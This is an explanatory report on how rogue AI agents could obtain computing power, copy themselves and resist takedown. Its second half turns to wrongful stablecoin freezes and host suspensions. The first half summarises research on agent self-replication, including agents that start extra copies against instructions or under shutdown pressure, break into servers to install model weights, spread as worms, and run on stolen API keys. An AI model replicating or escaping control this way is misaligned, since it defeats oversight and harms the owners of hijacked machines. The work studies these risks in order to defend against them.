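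Thieves who resell access to AI models have a reason to use as much of it as they can. Help Net Security reports that one resale service, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of leading models, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. The service has announced several outages, probably because victims revoked its stolen keys. Revocation can therefore interrupt the supply, but a reseller with other keys can resume service. Unit 42, a security research team at Palo Alto Networks, describes a large grey market of such vendors. A rogue agent that bought access from one would pay far less than it would to rent a processor, and the model's developer would see only the victim's key.

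Detection has to rely on patterns, because a single request made with a stolen key looks like any other. Business Standard (2026) lists warning signs including a sudden rise in requests, use of unusual models and activity from unfamiliar regions. In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim's AI services were off until the intruder turned them on. An alert for that change would catch even a thief who spends little.

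Intruders have also hijacked processors, and an agent that did the same would not have to depend on a closed model. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約*, a Japanese news report on an earlier Google study, describes an intruder who applied to raise the victim's limit on graphics processors and then ran an AI system on large machines in the victim's cloud account. A host might prevent such a theft by calling the customer before granting the request. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that some criminals also run agents in victims' accounts. Those agents work for people, but a rogue agent could use the computing power in the same way.

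### Can agents copy themselves?

A takedown matters less if the agent has already copied itself to another machine. Researchers have been testing agents' ability to copy themselves since at least 2023, but most tests leave out a step at which a company could intervene.

In early successful tests reported in 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University gave an agent access to a second machine and told it to install a working copy of itself there. An agent based on Qwen2.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials and one based on Llama 3.1 in five, according to *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The group later reported success with 11 of 32 systems. Fudan University's *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication* explains that the agent had to pass a sign-in step modelled on Google Cloud's, but this step ran on the researchers' own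 network. No company checked the agent's identity or asked for payment.

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) covers more of the process. It has separate tasks for obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out, installing them on other machines and staying there. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. The score counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten tries. If each try has the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 7% is enough for a score of 50%:

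$$1 - (1 - 0.07)^{10} \approx 0.52$$

RepliBench also didn't test whether the model could carry out all the steps in a row, where a failure at any step would have ended the attempt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now an old model, so its score is weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

#### Copying without an instruction to copy

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents copy themselves when their task doesn't mention copying. They ran ten trials for each of 21 models in each of two settings. Each agent ran an online service on a cluster, a group of machines managed together, and had permission to start more copies of the service.

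Zhang and colleagues measured the "overuse rate", the share of trials in which an agent started more copies than the task needed. In one setting, the agent had to bring response times back to normal after traffic rose, and two extra copies were enough. Over ten trials, Qwen-2.5-72b started 66 copies, more than needed every time, while Claude Sonnet 4 started 20 and never overused.

In the other setting, an automated process kept shutting copies down while the agent tried to keep its service available. Claude Sonnet 4's overuse rate rose to 90%, and Qwen-2.5-72b's fell to zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that over half of the models show a pronounced tendency toward "uncontrolled self-replication".

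"Uncontrolled" is too strong a word for what the agents did. They were using their permission to manage the cluster, and its owner could have deleted every copy. They also had instructions to keep the service available, so an agent that started too many copies may simply have been overcautious.

The evidence that threatening agents with shutdown makes them break rules is also weak. When Zhang and colleagues told o4-mini not to use the cluster's resources, it copied itself in two of ten trials, down from nine without that instruction. When they added that failure would lead to its shutdown, it copied itself in three. They write that the Claude models obeyed the restriction perfectly, but their results show Claude Sonnet 4 copying itself in every trial.

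To succeed in the study's shutdown setting, an agent had to set up a new service, separate from the one that the automated process was shrinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in 70% of trials. A host that stops only one suspicious program might therefore miss a copy elsewhere in the account, so it is safer to suspend the whole account.

#### Breaking in and copying

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, told an agent to break into a web server and obtain its login details. The agent then had to copy a complete, working model onto the server, along with the software to run it as an agent. The table shows how often this succeeded, excluding runs in which the model refused.

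| Model that carried out the attack | Model it installed | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |

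The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen because they have no access to their own weights. This shows that an agent on a closed model can launch an open-weight successor, which would keep running after the developer revoked the first agent's key.

In a longer test, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. The model broke into a server in the United States and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the next copy to a server in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. The machines came from three cloud providers, so no single provider could have stopped all the copies.

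The servers were easy targets, however. Each had one planted flaw and no defences, and each attacker's machine had the address of the next target. In separate tests with the larger Qwen model, the success rates at the three stages were 19%, 9% and 6%. Multiplying these rates suggests that an agent would complete the full chain about once in 1,000 attempts if it never retried a failed stage. An agent in the real world could retry, but each failure would give defenders another chance to notice it.

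Copying a model also creates a lot of network traffic. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* puts the weights at about 119 gigabytes, and others told the magazine that moving that much data through a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. Some of Air and colleagues' agents chose to download the weights from Hugging Face instead, which looks more like ordinary use. A host would then need other clues, such as a web server that suddenly starts running a language model.

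#### Machines that no host controls

Researchers at the University of Toronto built a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself, that ran an open-weight model on the machines it infected. Goldman (2026) reports in *A new AI-powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares* that it exploited nearly three-quarters of a simulated company network in a week. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), the researchers' own paper, describes individual attacks as fragile. The worm succeeded because many copies kept trying, and no single takedown could stop them all. Nicolas Papernot, who led the work, said in Engadget's *Researchers show how AI-powered worms could wreak havoc on the internet* that such a worm costs almost nothing to run once launched. Freezing its funds would therefore not stop it.

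A company could still disconnect its own infected machines. Home devices are harder because they have no host and their owners rarely look for intruders. In October 2026 researchers at Anthropic warned that small models might within months be able to spread across devices such as smart television boxes, according to an AFP report in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026). They based their estimate on Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices that peaked at more than two million. Such a worm would probably take days to make each copy, but nobody could shut it down centrally. The researchers called their estimate rough because it used one kind of device and one past network, and an outside expert noted that it had not been independently verified.

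### METR's argument about shutdown

In November 2024 METR, the research organisation that later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, published an analysis of "rogue replication", in which agents earn money, acquire processors and multiply outside human control. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a machine-written summary, the main argument is that agents could make substantial money from crime, for example by taking over part of an existing scam market, and could get processors through illegitimate channels. If they then hid their groups of machines well, the authorities would probably find it impractical to shut them down.

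METR nevertheless gave lower priority to setting a specific test threshold for this threat and focused on more general abilities, such as adapting to new situations. At the time, models were poor at the whole process. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 0% in 100 trials on tasks of this kind. METR's standard also went beyond copying by requiring an agent to earn money and use it to obtain more computing power. Neither the Fudan tests nor Palisade's would meet it.

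Since then, agents have become much better at copying themselves and at breaking into the machines they need. An agent that can steal processors doesn't have to earn money to pay for them, so it is now less reassuring when an agent fails METR's test on earning money. Meanwhile, developers have loosened their commitments. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy no longer lists autonomous replication among the abilities that trigger stronger safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category that doesn't delay releases.

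METR's pessimism applies less to hosts than to the authorities. Police may need a warrant and help from another country before they can switch off a server. A host needs neither, but it still has to find the right machine, so its ability to act depends heavily on whether METR is right to assume that the agents hide well.

### A race between copying and takedown

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose each copy of an agent makes new copies at an average rate b, and hosts remove copies at an average rate d. Starting from N<sub>0</sub> copies, the expected number after t days is

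$$N(t) = N_0\, e^{(b-d)t}$$

If each copy makes a new one every 30 days and hosts remove a copy after 20 days on average, then b = 1/30 and d = 1/20, and the number of copies halves about every 42 days. If removal takes 60 days on average, the number doubles about every 42 days instead. Removal time is counted from when a copy starts running, so a host that acts within an hour of a report can still be too slow if the report comes late.

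Takedowns work best while there are few copies, because the whole line can then die out by chance. In a version of this model where copying and removal happen at random times, a line that starts with one copy dies out with probability d/b, or with certainty if d is at least as large as b. With removal after 60 days, this probability is 1/2, even though the average number of copies grows. If the line starts with ten copies, the probability is (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.1%.

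So far, every host cooperates. Now suppose that only a share q of new copies land with hosts that remove them, and the remaining 1 − q land where nobody acts. The copies that nobody removes go on producing others, and a share 1 − q of these are also safe. This part of the population therefore grows at a rate of at least b(1 − q), however quickly the cooperating hosts work. The actual rate is higher, because copies at cooperating hosts can also place new ones elsewhere before their removal:

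$$\lambda = \frac{(b-d) + \sqrt{(b-d)^2 + 4bd(1-q)}}{2}$$

The table keeps one new copy every 30 days and has cooperating hosts remove copies after 20 days.

| Share of new copies that land where nobody acts | Long-run change in the number of copies | If cooperating hosts removed copies instantly |
|---|---|---|
| None | Halves every 42 days | No copies left |
| 1% | Doubles in about 2 years | Doubles in about 5.7 years |
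| 10% | Doubles in 99 days | Doubles in 208 days |
| 50% | Doubles in 32 days | Doubles in 42 days |

Without takedowns, the number of copies would double every 21 days. Partial cooperation slows this growth a lot but can't reverse it while some copies are safe from removal. If 10% of new copies are safe and removing the others takes 20 days, the number doubles every 99 days. Cutting removal to one day lengthens the doubling time only to about 202 days. Reducing the safe share to 1% lengthens it to two years, even if removal still takes 20 days. Once most hosts respond reasonably fast, persuading another host to cooperate slows growth more than making the others faster.

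The outcome also depends heavily on whether the agent rents or steals its machines. An agent that earns $870 a month and pays $730 for a processor needs more than five months to save another month's rent. If all hosts cooperated and found each copy within three or four months, they would easily remove copies faster than the agent could add them. If an agent could break into real machines as fast as Palisade's did in its test, it would make a copy every hour, and hosts would have to remove each one in less than an hour. Real targets are much harder to find and enter, so an agent that steals machines would probably copy itself at a rate somewhere between these two.

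Some hosts ignore complaints deliberately and are known as "bulletproof" hosts, while others are too small to answer them. An agent may find little suitable computing power at either kind, since data-centre processors are expensive and an ordinary web server can't run a capable model at a useful speed. These hosts also depend on suppliers, who may object to what they host, as happened with 8chan. But one host that had enough processors and ignored complaints could keep a small group of copies of the agent running for as long as they paid.

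The exponential growth in the table would eventually stop, because the copies would run out of money or of machines from which nobody removes them. If uncooperative hosts had room for only 200 copies, any more would have to run on hosts that remove them. Copies that pay rent might also compete for the same customers, which would lower each one's income and slow the copying before the space was full. Copies on hijacked home devices would not reach either limit for a long time, but only the least capable models are small enough to run there.

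## What happens to people cut off by mistake

A host that removes suspicious programs within hours will sometimes remove an honest customer's, as Google did with Railway. Some holders of frozen tokens say issuers make the same kind of mistake with money. Of five disputed freezes from 2025 and 2026, one ended within hours and another has lasted more than a year.

### Two lawsuits against Tether

Conduit, which handles cross-border payments for businesses, sued Tether in a federal court in New York on 5 October 2026. It says Tether froze its treasury wallet on 24 September 2025 and that $2.76 million in USDT is still stuck there. According to the complaint, as reported in iProUP's *Empresa demanda a Tether y reclama u$s2,76 millones en USDT congelados* (2026), the wallet had previously handled 4,427 transactions worth more than $1.1 billion. The wallet was four months old at the time, so it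 had handled an average of almost $9 million a day. The frozen amount is small next to that, but a payment company constantly reuses its working capital. Conduit says the loss forced it to lay off staff and close offices.

The freeze stems from a Brazilian police investigation of two financial intermediaries, one of which, Onix, had been a Conduit customer. Conduit relies heavily on the dates. According to the Turkish news report *Tether'e milyon dolarlık USDT davası* (2026), Onix made its last transaction through Conduit on 22 April 2025, and Conduit created the wallet on 20 May. Conduit also says the wallet never held any of Onix's money, but the dates alone don't prove this, because Conduit could have filled the new wallet from an older one that had received payments from Onix. Whether that would taint the new wallet depends on the tracing rule, as it did for the shopkeeper with the stolen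 $100.

The parties may also disagree about who picked the wallet. Deman's *Bevroren USDT* (2026) reports Conduit's claim that the Brazilian police gave T3, a unit Tether ran with Tron and TRM Labs, a list of suspicious addresses that didn't include Conduit's wallet. Conduit says a Brazilian filing from July 2026 indicates that T3 added other addresses based on its own analysis. The filing isn't public, so outsiders can't check that reading. BTC-Echo's *Tether wird verklagt* (2026) adds that, according to Conduit, a Brazilian court confirmed that the company is not under investigation. Tether had not replied publicly by 7 October. In early November, *Криптовалюта с выключателем* (2026), a column in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, described the case as still under way.

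Two Thai businessmen, Nutthawat Rukthammachalern and Natthawat Kasamvilas, had sued Tether in the same court on 31 August over $42.4 million in USDT at ten Ethereum addresses. The Defiant's *Tether Froze $42.4 Million Three Months Before A Seizure Warrant, Lawsuit Says* (2026) confirmed from the ledger that Tether froze all ten addresses within two and a half minutes on 30 October 2025. A magistrate judge in North Carolina issued the seizure warrant 112 days later, on 19 February 2026. The plaintiffs say that Tether had only an informal request from an agent of Homeland Security Investigations, a US federal agency, when it froze the money.

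Tether called the lawsuit a "baseless attempt to interfere" with its work for law enforcement, according to CryptoPotato's *Two Thai Businessmen Sue Tether Over $42.4M USDT Freeze* (2026). Investigators had linked one of the wallets, which held about $26.1 million, to laundering money from romance and investment scams. CryptoPotato says the two businessmen don't dispute this link in the lawsuit. They may still contest it elsewhere, because Exame's *Tether é processada após bloquear US$ 42 milhões em USDT de empresários* (2026) reports that on 31 July they asked the North Carolina court to return the money. They say they bought the tokens from third parties, so they could be innocent even if the tokens came from a scam.

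The warrant shows that a judge found the government's suspicion strong enough to justify a seizure, but it doesn't settle whether Tether was entitled to hold the money for the 112 days beforehand. It is also unclear whether the original tokens still exist. The warrant ordered Tether to destroy them and issue new ones to the government, and five days later the authorities announced a $61 million seizure and thanked Tether for the transfer. Yet the lawsuit still seeks an order forbidding the destruction of the original tokens.

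### Court orders and shared wallets

Court-ordered freezes can also be wrong. Zama runs a service whose users deposit USDC in a shared contract and receive cUSDC, a token whose balances are encrypted on the ledger. On 30 May 2026 Circle froze the whole contract, which held about $12.6 million.

The order came from a dispute unrelated to Zama. Three investment funds had accused the founder of another project, Overnight Finance, of misappropriating more than $15 million. Judge P. Casey Pitts of the Northern District of California had granted them a temporary restraining order after hearing only their side, according to The Defiant's *US Court Lifts Circle Freeze on Zama's $12.5M cUSDC Contract*. Zama (2026) says that one depositor connected with the dispute had supplied more than 99% of the USDC in the contract. The other depositors' combined share was therefore less than about $126,000, but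 the freeze locked them out as well. Zama then paused this contract and two others as a precaution, including one for USDT, which also affected people who held no cUSDC.

Zama's lawyers worked through the weekend, and Judge Pitts lifted the freeze on Monday, 1 June. Zama says the judge found it unwarranted. The funds' lawsuit against the founder continues.

It isn't certain where the mistake began. The Defiant's *Circle Freeze on Zama's Confidential USDC Locks $12.6M of User Funds* says that the order named the shared contract, and Zama says the same. A later Defiant article says that the order named the depositor's wallet, in which case Circle went further than the judge had asked. The investigator ZachXBT blamed the plaintiffs, alleging that they had misrepresented how the depositor and the contract were related. Circle did not publicly explain the freeze at the time. It had foreseen the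 general problem, though, since an older version of its policy on blocking addresses has a separate clause for orders that cover a platform's pooled funds.

Judges grant such orders without hearing the other side because a warning would let the holder move the tokens. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York gave this reason when ordering a freeze of USDC in *Hurlock v. Kelsier Labs*. According to the order, a temporary freeze "poses minimal hardship to the Defendants", who could challenge it at the next hearing. The judge required only a nominal bond.

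If the freeze turns out to be wrong, the bond is there to compensate the party the court restrained. US courts generally limit that compensation to the amount of the bond, so a nominal bond pays for almost nothing. The judge's reasoning works for a defendant who will be at the next hearing, but less well for people like Zama's other depositors, who were not parties and had no warning.

Newton AC/DC Fund, the lead plaintiff in the case that reached Zama, had used this tactic before. In 2024 it asked a New Jersey court to have Circle block tokens in a different dispute, as Judge Kirsch records in *Newton AC/DC Fund L.P. v. Hector DAO*.

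In March 2026 Circle froze 16 business wallets in connection with a sealed civil case. Coinspeaker's *Circle Unfreezes One of 16 Blacklisted USDC Crypto Wallets Following Backlash* reports that Circle had blacklisted about 372 addresses since USDC began, so this case accounted for about 4% of them. Because the case is sealed, outsiders can't see what the businesses had supposedly done or whether the order described their wallets correctly. Circle soon released one of the 16. According to CryptoSlate's *Circle's USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny after blocked wallets*, Circle's policy allows this only after formal confirmation that the legal or security reason no longer applies. If Circle followed its policy, someone with authority over the order must have agreed that it should not cover that wallet. The release doesn't show whether the other 15 freezes were correct.

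The shortest of the five freezes hit the vaults of THORChain, the network that the Binance thieves later used to exchange currencies. It began on 9 October 2026 and ended within hours. The vaults pool many people's money, so the freeze affected users with no connection to any theft. THORChain had recently refused to block funds stolen from Bitget, an exchange that lost over $380 million. In the two days after that theft, THORChain processed $678 million, compared with $20 million to $60 million on a normal day, according to Protos' *THORChain refuses to block Bitget funds, despite pausing after own hack*. An issuer could therefore have had good reason to suspect some of the money passing through the vaults. But there is no publicly stated link between the refusal and the freeze, and the quick release suggests that the issuer reconsidered freezing a shared pool.

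In US federal courts, a restraining order granted without hearing the other side normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it, but Tether's own freezes have no expiry date. Zama resumed business after three days, while Conduit was still waiting after a year, although it also helped Zama that a judge had already scheduled a hearing.

### Asking the company

The cheapest route is to ask the issuer to lift the freeze. EMM Legal advises the holder to find out first whether Tether, a police force or a sanctions listing was behind it, because this determines who has to be persuaded. The holder should then send Tether documents showing where the money came from, what the payments were for and who ultimately owns the wallet. Ideally, these show that the wallet was near suspicious activity but took no part in it.

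Holders can't easily rebut an accusation that nobody has explained, and Tether often refers them elsewhere for the explanation. It sent the Thai businessmen to the Homeland Security agent and Conduit to the Brazilian police. Conduit says the police confirmed that its wallet wasn't among those they had asked Tether to freeze, which would mean they had no request against Conduit to withdraw.

Riverstone, a Texas company, had a similar experience. In April 2025 Tether froze $44.7 million in eight wallets Riverstone controlled, allegedly at the request of a local police department in Bulgaria. DL News' *Tether froze $44m in crypto for the Bulgarian police* reports Riverstone's claim that Tether directed it to that department, which ignored its inquiries. The freeze may not have been a mistake, though, because the blockchain investigator ZachXBT traced the money back several steps to investment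 scams. Riverstone sued in October 2025, in a case Law360 lists as *Riverstone Consultancy Inc. v. Tether Holdings Limited et al* (2025). No outcome is publicly known.

Referring people to the police makes sense when the police asked for the freeze and have the evidence. It is much harder to defend when Tether itself chose which address to freeze, because then only Tether can explain the choice.

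### Contract claims

A customer with an account can argue that the company broke its contract, but the company wrote that contract and usually gave itself wide discretion. According to *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk*, Tether's terms allow a freeze whenever the company judges it prudent. A customer would therefore have to show that Tether abused this discretion, which is harder than showing that it made a mistake.

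Many holders can't bring even this claim, because they bought USDT from an exchange or received it as payment and never signed up with Tether, so they have no contract to sue on. The Thai businessmen say they got theirs this way. But without a contract, Tether may also be unable to rely on its terms against them, including its right to freeze. Tether could answer that its terms and the blacklist code are public, so anyone who buys USDT buys a token that the issuer can freeze. No court is known to have decided this point in a case involving a buyer like the businessmen.

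Public promises about freezing probably don't help much either. In a 2022 statement reposted in Coinlive's *Tether U S Law Enforcement Has Not Contacted Tether*, Tether said that it complied with legitimate police requests to freeze private wallets but that "we do not freeze wallets of exchanges/services". Conduit is a service, but it says the wallet held its own money and not its customers', so the statement may not cover that wallet. Companies can also change a policy like this more easily than a contract.

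Other customers' contracts with an issuer can make a freeze worse. Circle warns on its *Legal & Privacy* page that it may have to close the account of a customer who deals with blocked addresses. A business whose address Circle freezes by mistake could therefore lose trading partners, who may not want to risk their own accounts.

### Property claims and the interest

A holder without a contract can claim that the issuer interfered with his property. Conduit, the Thai businessmen and Riverstone all accuse Tether of conversion, or wrongfully exercising control over someone else's property. The Thai businessmen also accuse it of trespass to chattels, a related claim for less complete interference.

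Conversion originally concerned physical things, but New York's highest court extended it to some electronic records in 2007. Tether's freeze didn't remove the tokens from the Thai plaintiffs' wallets, but a token that nobody can send is worth very little to its owner. The harder question is probably whether Tether's control was wrongful. An issuer has a strong defence if a valid order requires the freeze, and a weaker one if it acted on an informal request. By Conduit's account, there wasn't even a request in its case.

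The plaintiffs also want the interest. Tether backs the USDT in circulation with reserves, mostly US government debt, and keeps what they earn. It continues to earn interest during a freeze, because the frozen tokens still exist and Tether holds the reserves behind them. At an assumed yield of 4% a year, the reserves behind Conduit's tokens earn about $110,000 annually, and those behind the Thai businessmen's tokens would have earned about $520,000 in the 112 days before the warrant.

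Tether also keeps the interest on unfrozen tokens. If Conduit had spent its USDT, someone else would have held the tokens and Tether would have earned the same amount. The freeze gives Tether extra income only if the holder, or a later holder, would otherwise have redeemed the tokens for dollars. That weakens the claim that the freeze unjustly enriched Tether. A claim for Conduit's own losses seems stronger, because Conduit could have used the money in its business or earned interest on it.

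Both kinds of claim are slow, and Tether may destroy the tokens before the claim is resolved. EMM Legal recommends asking a court for an urgent injunction if Tether is about to do so, since afterwards the holder can only seek compensation. If a government tries to keep the money, US civil forfeiture law protects a buyer who can prove that they paid for the tokens and had no reason to suspect a crime.

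### Regulators

Regulators are most useful when the freeze results from a sanctions listing. OFAC has a procedure for releasing property that a company blocked because it mistook the owner for someone else, and people on the list can ask to be removed.

For other freezes, a complaint may lead a regulator to examine an issuer's procedures, but it rarely gets an individual's money back. Tether is based in El Salvador, which makes this route even harder for holders elsewhere. The GENIUS Act's review won't help someone whose tokens an issuer froze on its own judgement, because there would be no order to review.

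### Parler against AWS

Cloud customers have a contract with their host, but it may not help them much. After AWS cut off Parler in January 2021, Parler sued and asked a federal court in Seattle to order AWS to restore its service while the case continued. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused on 21 January.

To get such an order, Parler had to show, among other things, that it was likely to win. It argued that AWS should have given it 30 days to fix any breach. Judge Rothstein pointed to the next clause in the agreement, which let AWS suspend or terminate service immediately if the customer was in breach, and Parler had not denied being in breach. She found almost no evidence for Parler's claim that AWS had conspired with Twitter to eliminate a competitor. She also noted Parler's concession that money could compensate for much of the harm, and rejected the idea that the public interest favoured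 making AWS host violent content. The free speech guarantee in the US Constitution was not at issue, because it restricts the government and not private companies.

The ruling was preliminary, so it didn't settle whether AWS had broken the contract. Parler dropped the federal case in March and sued in state court instead.

An innocent customer would be in a better position than Parler because she could deny any breach. But AWS may also suspend a customer when it "reasonably determines" that her use poses a security risk. She would have to show that AWS was unreasonable as well as wrong, and a suspension triggered by software that mistook normal traffic for an attack might still count as reasonable. AWS's standard terms have also long capped what it pays at roughly a year's fees and excluded lost profits, so even a customer who won could recover far less than she lost if her business depended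 on its servers.

### What EU law requires of hosts

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, gives customers in the EU some rights that don't depend on the contract. If a host restricts a customer because information she provided is illegal or violates its terms, it has to tell her why by the time the restriction takes effect. This applies to removing content, suspending the service and closing the account. The explanation must include the facts the host relied on, the law or contract term in question, whether it used automated tools, and how the customer can challenge the decision.

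The Act requires more of online platforms, such as social networks, which host their users' content and also spread it to the public. A cloud company that only supplies infrastructure is generally not an online platform.

| Duty towards a restricted customer | Host | Online platform |
|---|---|---|
| Give specific reasons | Yes | Yes |
| Accept free complaints for at least six months | No | Yes |
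| Have qualified staff supervise complaint decisions | No | Yes |
| Engage with a certified out-of-court dispute body, whose decisions are not binding | No | Yes |
| Warn a user before suspending her for repeatedly posting clearly illegal content | No | Yes |

The smallest platforms are largely exempt from these extra duties. Hosts don't have to give reasons when they act on an official order, or when they have no contact details for the customer.

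AWS would therefore probably owe a suspended customer in Germany an explanation but no internal appeal. Even the duty to explain is debatable if the complaint is about what the customer's program did, such as scanning other computers, because the Act refers to "information" that is illegal or against the terms. A shielding service such as Cloudflare's probably has no duty to give reasons, because the Act treats services that only pass on or temporarily copy a site's content separately from hosting. The duty doesn't cover freezes by stablecoin issuers either, because they don't host anything.

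### Reading the low removal rate

Tether may demand strong evidence before it lifts a freeze, as EMM Legal infers from the 3.6% removal rate, but the rate alone doesn't show this. It could be low because Tether freezes few addresses by mistake, because its appeals process is weak, or some of each. Suppose an issuer freezes 100 addresses, five of them by mistake, and releases four of the five on appeal. If 40 of the 100 freezes were mistakes and the issuer released only one in ten of those, it would also release four addresses.

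To tell them apart, outsiders would need to know how many holders appealed, what evidence they offered and how the company decided. Tether doesn't publish this. Lawsuits are a poor substitute because few people can afford one. The lawsuits by Conduit, the Thai businessmen and Riverstone concern frozen sums of $2.76 million, $42.4 million and $44.7 million. Someone with $500 in a frozen wallet would spend more than that on a lawyer, so small mistakes may never become public.

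### Mistakes about AI agents

No issuer or host is publicly known to have mistaken a lawful AI agent for a rogue one. If one did, the agent could not sue or sign an appeal, so a person or company would have to. Three kinds of people could be harmed, and their options differ.

When an agent is cut off by mistake, the most obvious victim is its operator. Suppose a company runs a trading agent that moves large sums quickly, and an exchange's software flags it, as the detector in Juvinski and colleagues' test flagged legitimate arbitrage bots. The operator usually has a contract with the exchange or host, and it can produce logs showing what the agent was doing and who was in charge of it, so it would have better evidence than most people who dispute a freeze. But if the agent kept its money in a self-held wallet, the operator might have no contract with the issuer and would be in much the same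 position as the Thai businessmen.

Other customers can be cut off because they share an account or a wallet with the agent. A small hosting company might run a thousand customers' programs on one AWS account, and one of those programs might be a rogue agent. If AWS suspends the whole account, the other 999 customers go offline too. They have no contract with AWS and can complain only to the small host, which is offline itself. A narrower suspension would avoid this but might leave a copy of the agent running. Zama plans to reduce a similar problem with pooled money. If Circle freezes a user's USDC address, Zama's software will automatically freeze that user's cUSDC and leave everyone else's alone.

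People whom the agent paid are the hardest to protect. The average payment through x402 is about 32 cents, so an agent that spent $3,200 could have paid 10,000 different sellers. Under the strictest tracing rule, each payment would taint the seller's entire balance. Because a freeze applies to a whole address, an issuer that followed this rule could lock up a seller's savings over 32 cents. The seller would have no contract with the issuer and no way of knowing that the customer was a rogue agent. Like Conduit, she would have to prove that she had nothing to do with someone else's wrongdoing, but she probably couldn't afford a lawsuit.

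## Who should decide on a cut-off

If an issuer or host cuts someone off by mistake, that person usually has to persuade the same company to reverse its decision. People have argued for years about whether companies should have this power. Most of that argument concerns websites and free speech, so only part of it applies to rogue AI agents.

### Neutral infrastructure and its critics

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, wants the companies that keep the internet running to serve every customer the law allows. After Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms, EFF again made this case, arguing that these companies are rarely well placed to judge harm and that their interventions do the most harm to people with few alternatives. In 2018 Cloudflare refused service to Switter, a site where sex workers met and vetted clients, and attributed the decision to its attempts to understand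 a new US anti-trafficking law. The press paid much less attention to that decision than to the Kiwi Farms one.

EFF wants internet providers to stay neutral, but it places payment processors and DDoS protection in a grey area. A site with skilled programmers can build its own DDoS protection, as Kiwi Farms did with free software, while a payment processor is harder to replace.

In *The Internet's Ultimate Censors*, published in Persuasion, Elizabeth Nolan Brown argues that a company that never judges its customers can easily resist pressure to drop one. Once it gives in, every later refusal to drop a customer looks like approval of that customer. She still opposes laws that would force companies to serve everyone.

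Cloudflare's Matthew Prince largely agreed with these arguments but acted against them. In the 2019 post announcing that Cloudflare was dropping 8chan, he wrote that the company was not a government and that its commercial success gave it no political legitimacy to decide which content was good or bad. In *Content Moderation in the Stack*, a podcast episode hosted by Douek, Cloudflare's Alissa Starzak said the company had left room for a very narrow exception when someone might be at risk. She added that a company willing to act will receive demands to act "all the time on all sorts of different things".

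The ADL in effect holds Cloudflare responsible for choosing to keep serving a site. Its *Keeping the Lights On* points out that Cloudflare stores temporary copies of its customers' pages and protects their sites from attacks that would otherwise take them offline. Cloudflare would rather leave decisions about content to hosts and site owners, but the ADL notes that extremist sites often choose offshore hosts that ignore complaints. The ADL wants Cloudflare to drop sites devoted to violence or hatred and use narrower measures against sites with mixed content.

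The ADL is right that Cloudflare can't avoid responsibility just by calling itself neutral. But one of the ADL's examples also supports EFF's position. After an ADL report, Cloudflare acted against American Futurist, a white supremacist publisher, and later restored the publisher's service. One of those decisions was presumably wrong, and the public doesn't know what rule Cloudflare applied in either.

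### What changes when the target is a program

The arguments about speech are much weaker when the target is a rogue agent. Nolan Brown's preferred remedy for bad speech is more speech, which does nothing against a program that steals passwords. Switching off an agent that mines cryptocurrency on stolen processors doesn't silence anyone. Cloudflare already treats technical abuse differently from speech. The ADL's argument gets stronger, because a host that knowingly keeps a rogue agent running supplies the computing power for whatever the agent does next.

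Concerns about free speech apply again if the agent publishes something, or if someone dishonestly calls a program "rogue". For example, a dissident might run a program that posts anonymously, and a government might report it as an escaped AI.

The risk of error remains, because neither a wallet nor a server account shows whether anyone still controls the program using it.

Favouritism may be a bigger problem than it was with websites. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out servers and also develop AI models, so each could be quicker to suspect and switch off an agent built on a competitor's model than one built on its own. Issuers also have important business partners they could favour.

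Cloudflare's experience with authoritarian governments suggests that the argument about precedent also holds. If companies agreed to cut off any "dangerous AI", officials could stretch the term to cover privacy tools or a critic's software. A rule based on conduct, such as breaking into computers or spending stolen money, would be harder to stretch.

### WikiLeaks and informal pressure

In late November 2010 WikiLeaks and several newspapers began publishing confidential US diplomatic cables. WikiLeaks moved its site to AWS after attackers flooded its previous servers with traffic. Staff of Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, contacted Amazon about the site. AWS removed it on 1 December, and Lieberman called on other companies to do the same.

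AWS denied that a government inquiry had caused its decision. It said WikiLeaks had broken its terms by publishing material it had no rights to and by putting people at risk. Within a week, PayPal, MasterCard and Visa had stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks. A PayPal executive cited a State Department letter to WikiLeaks that described its possession of the cables as a continuing violation of US law.

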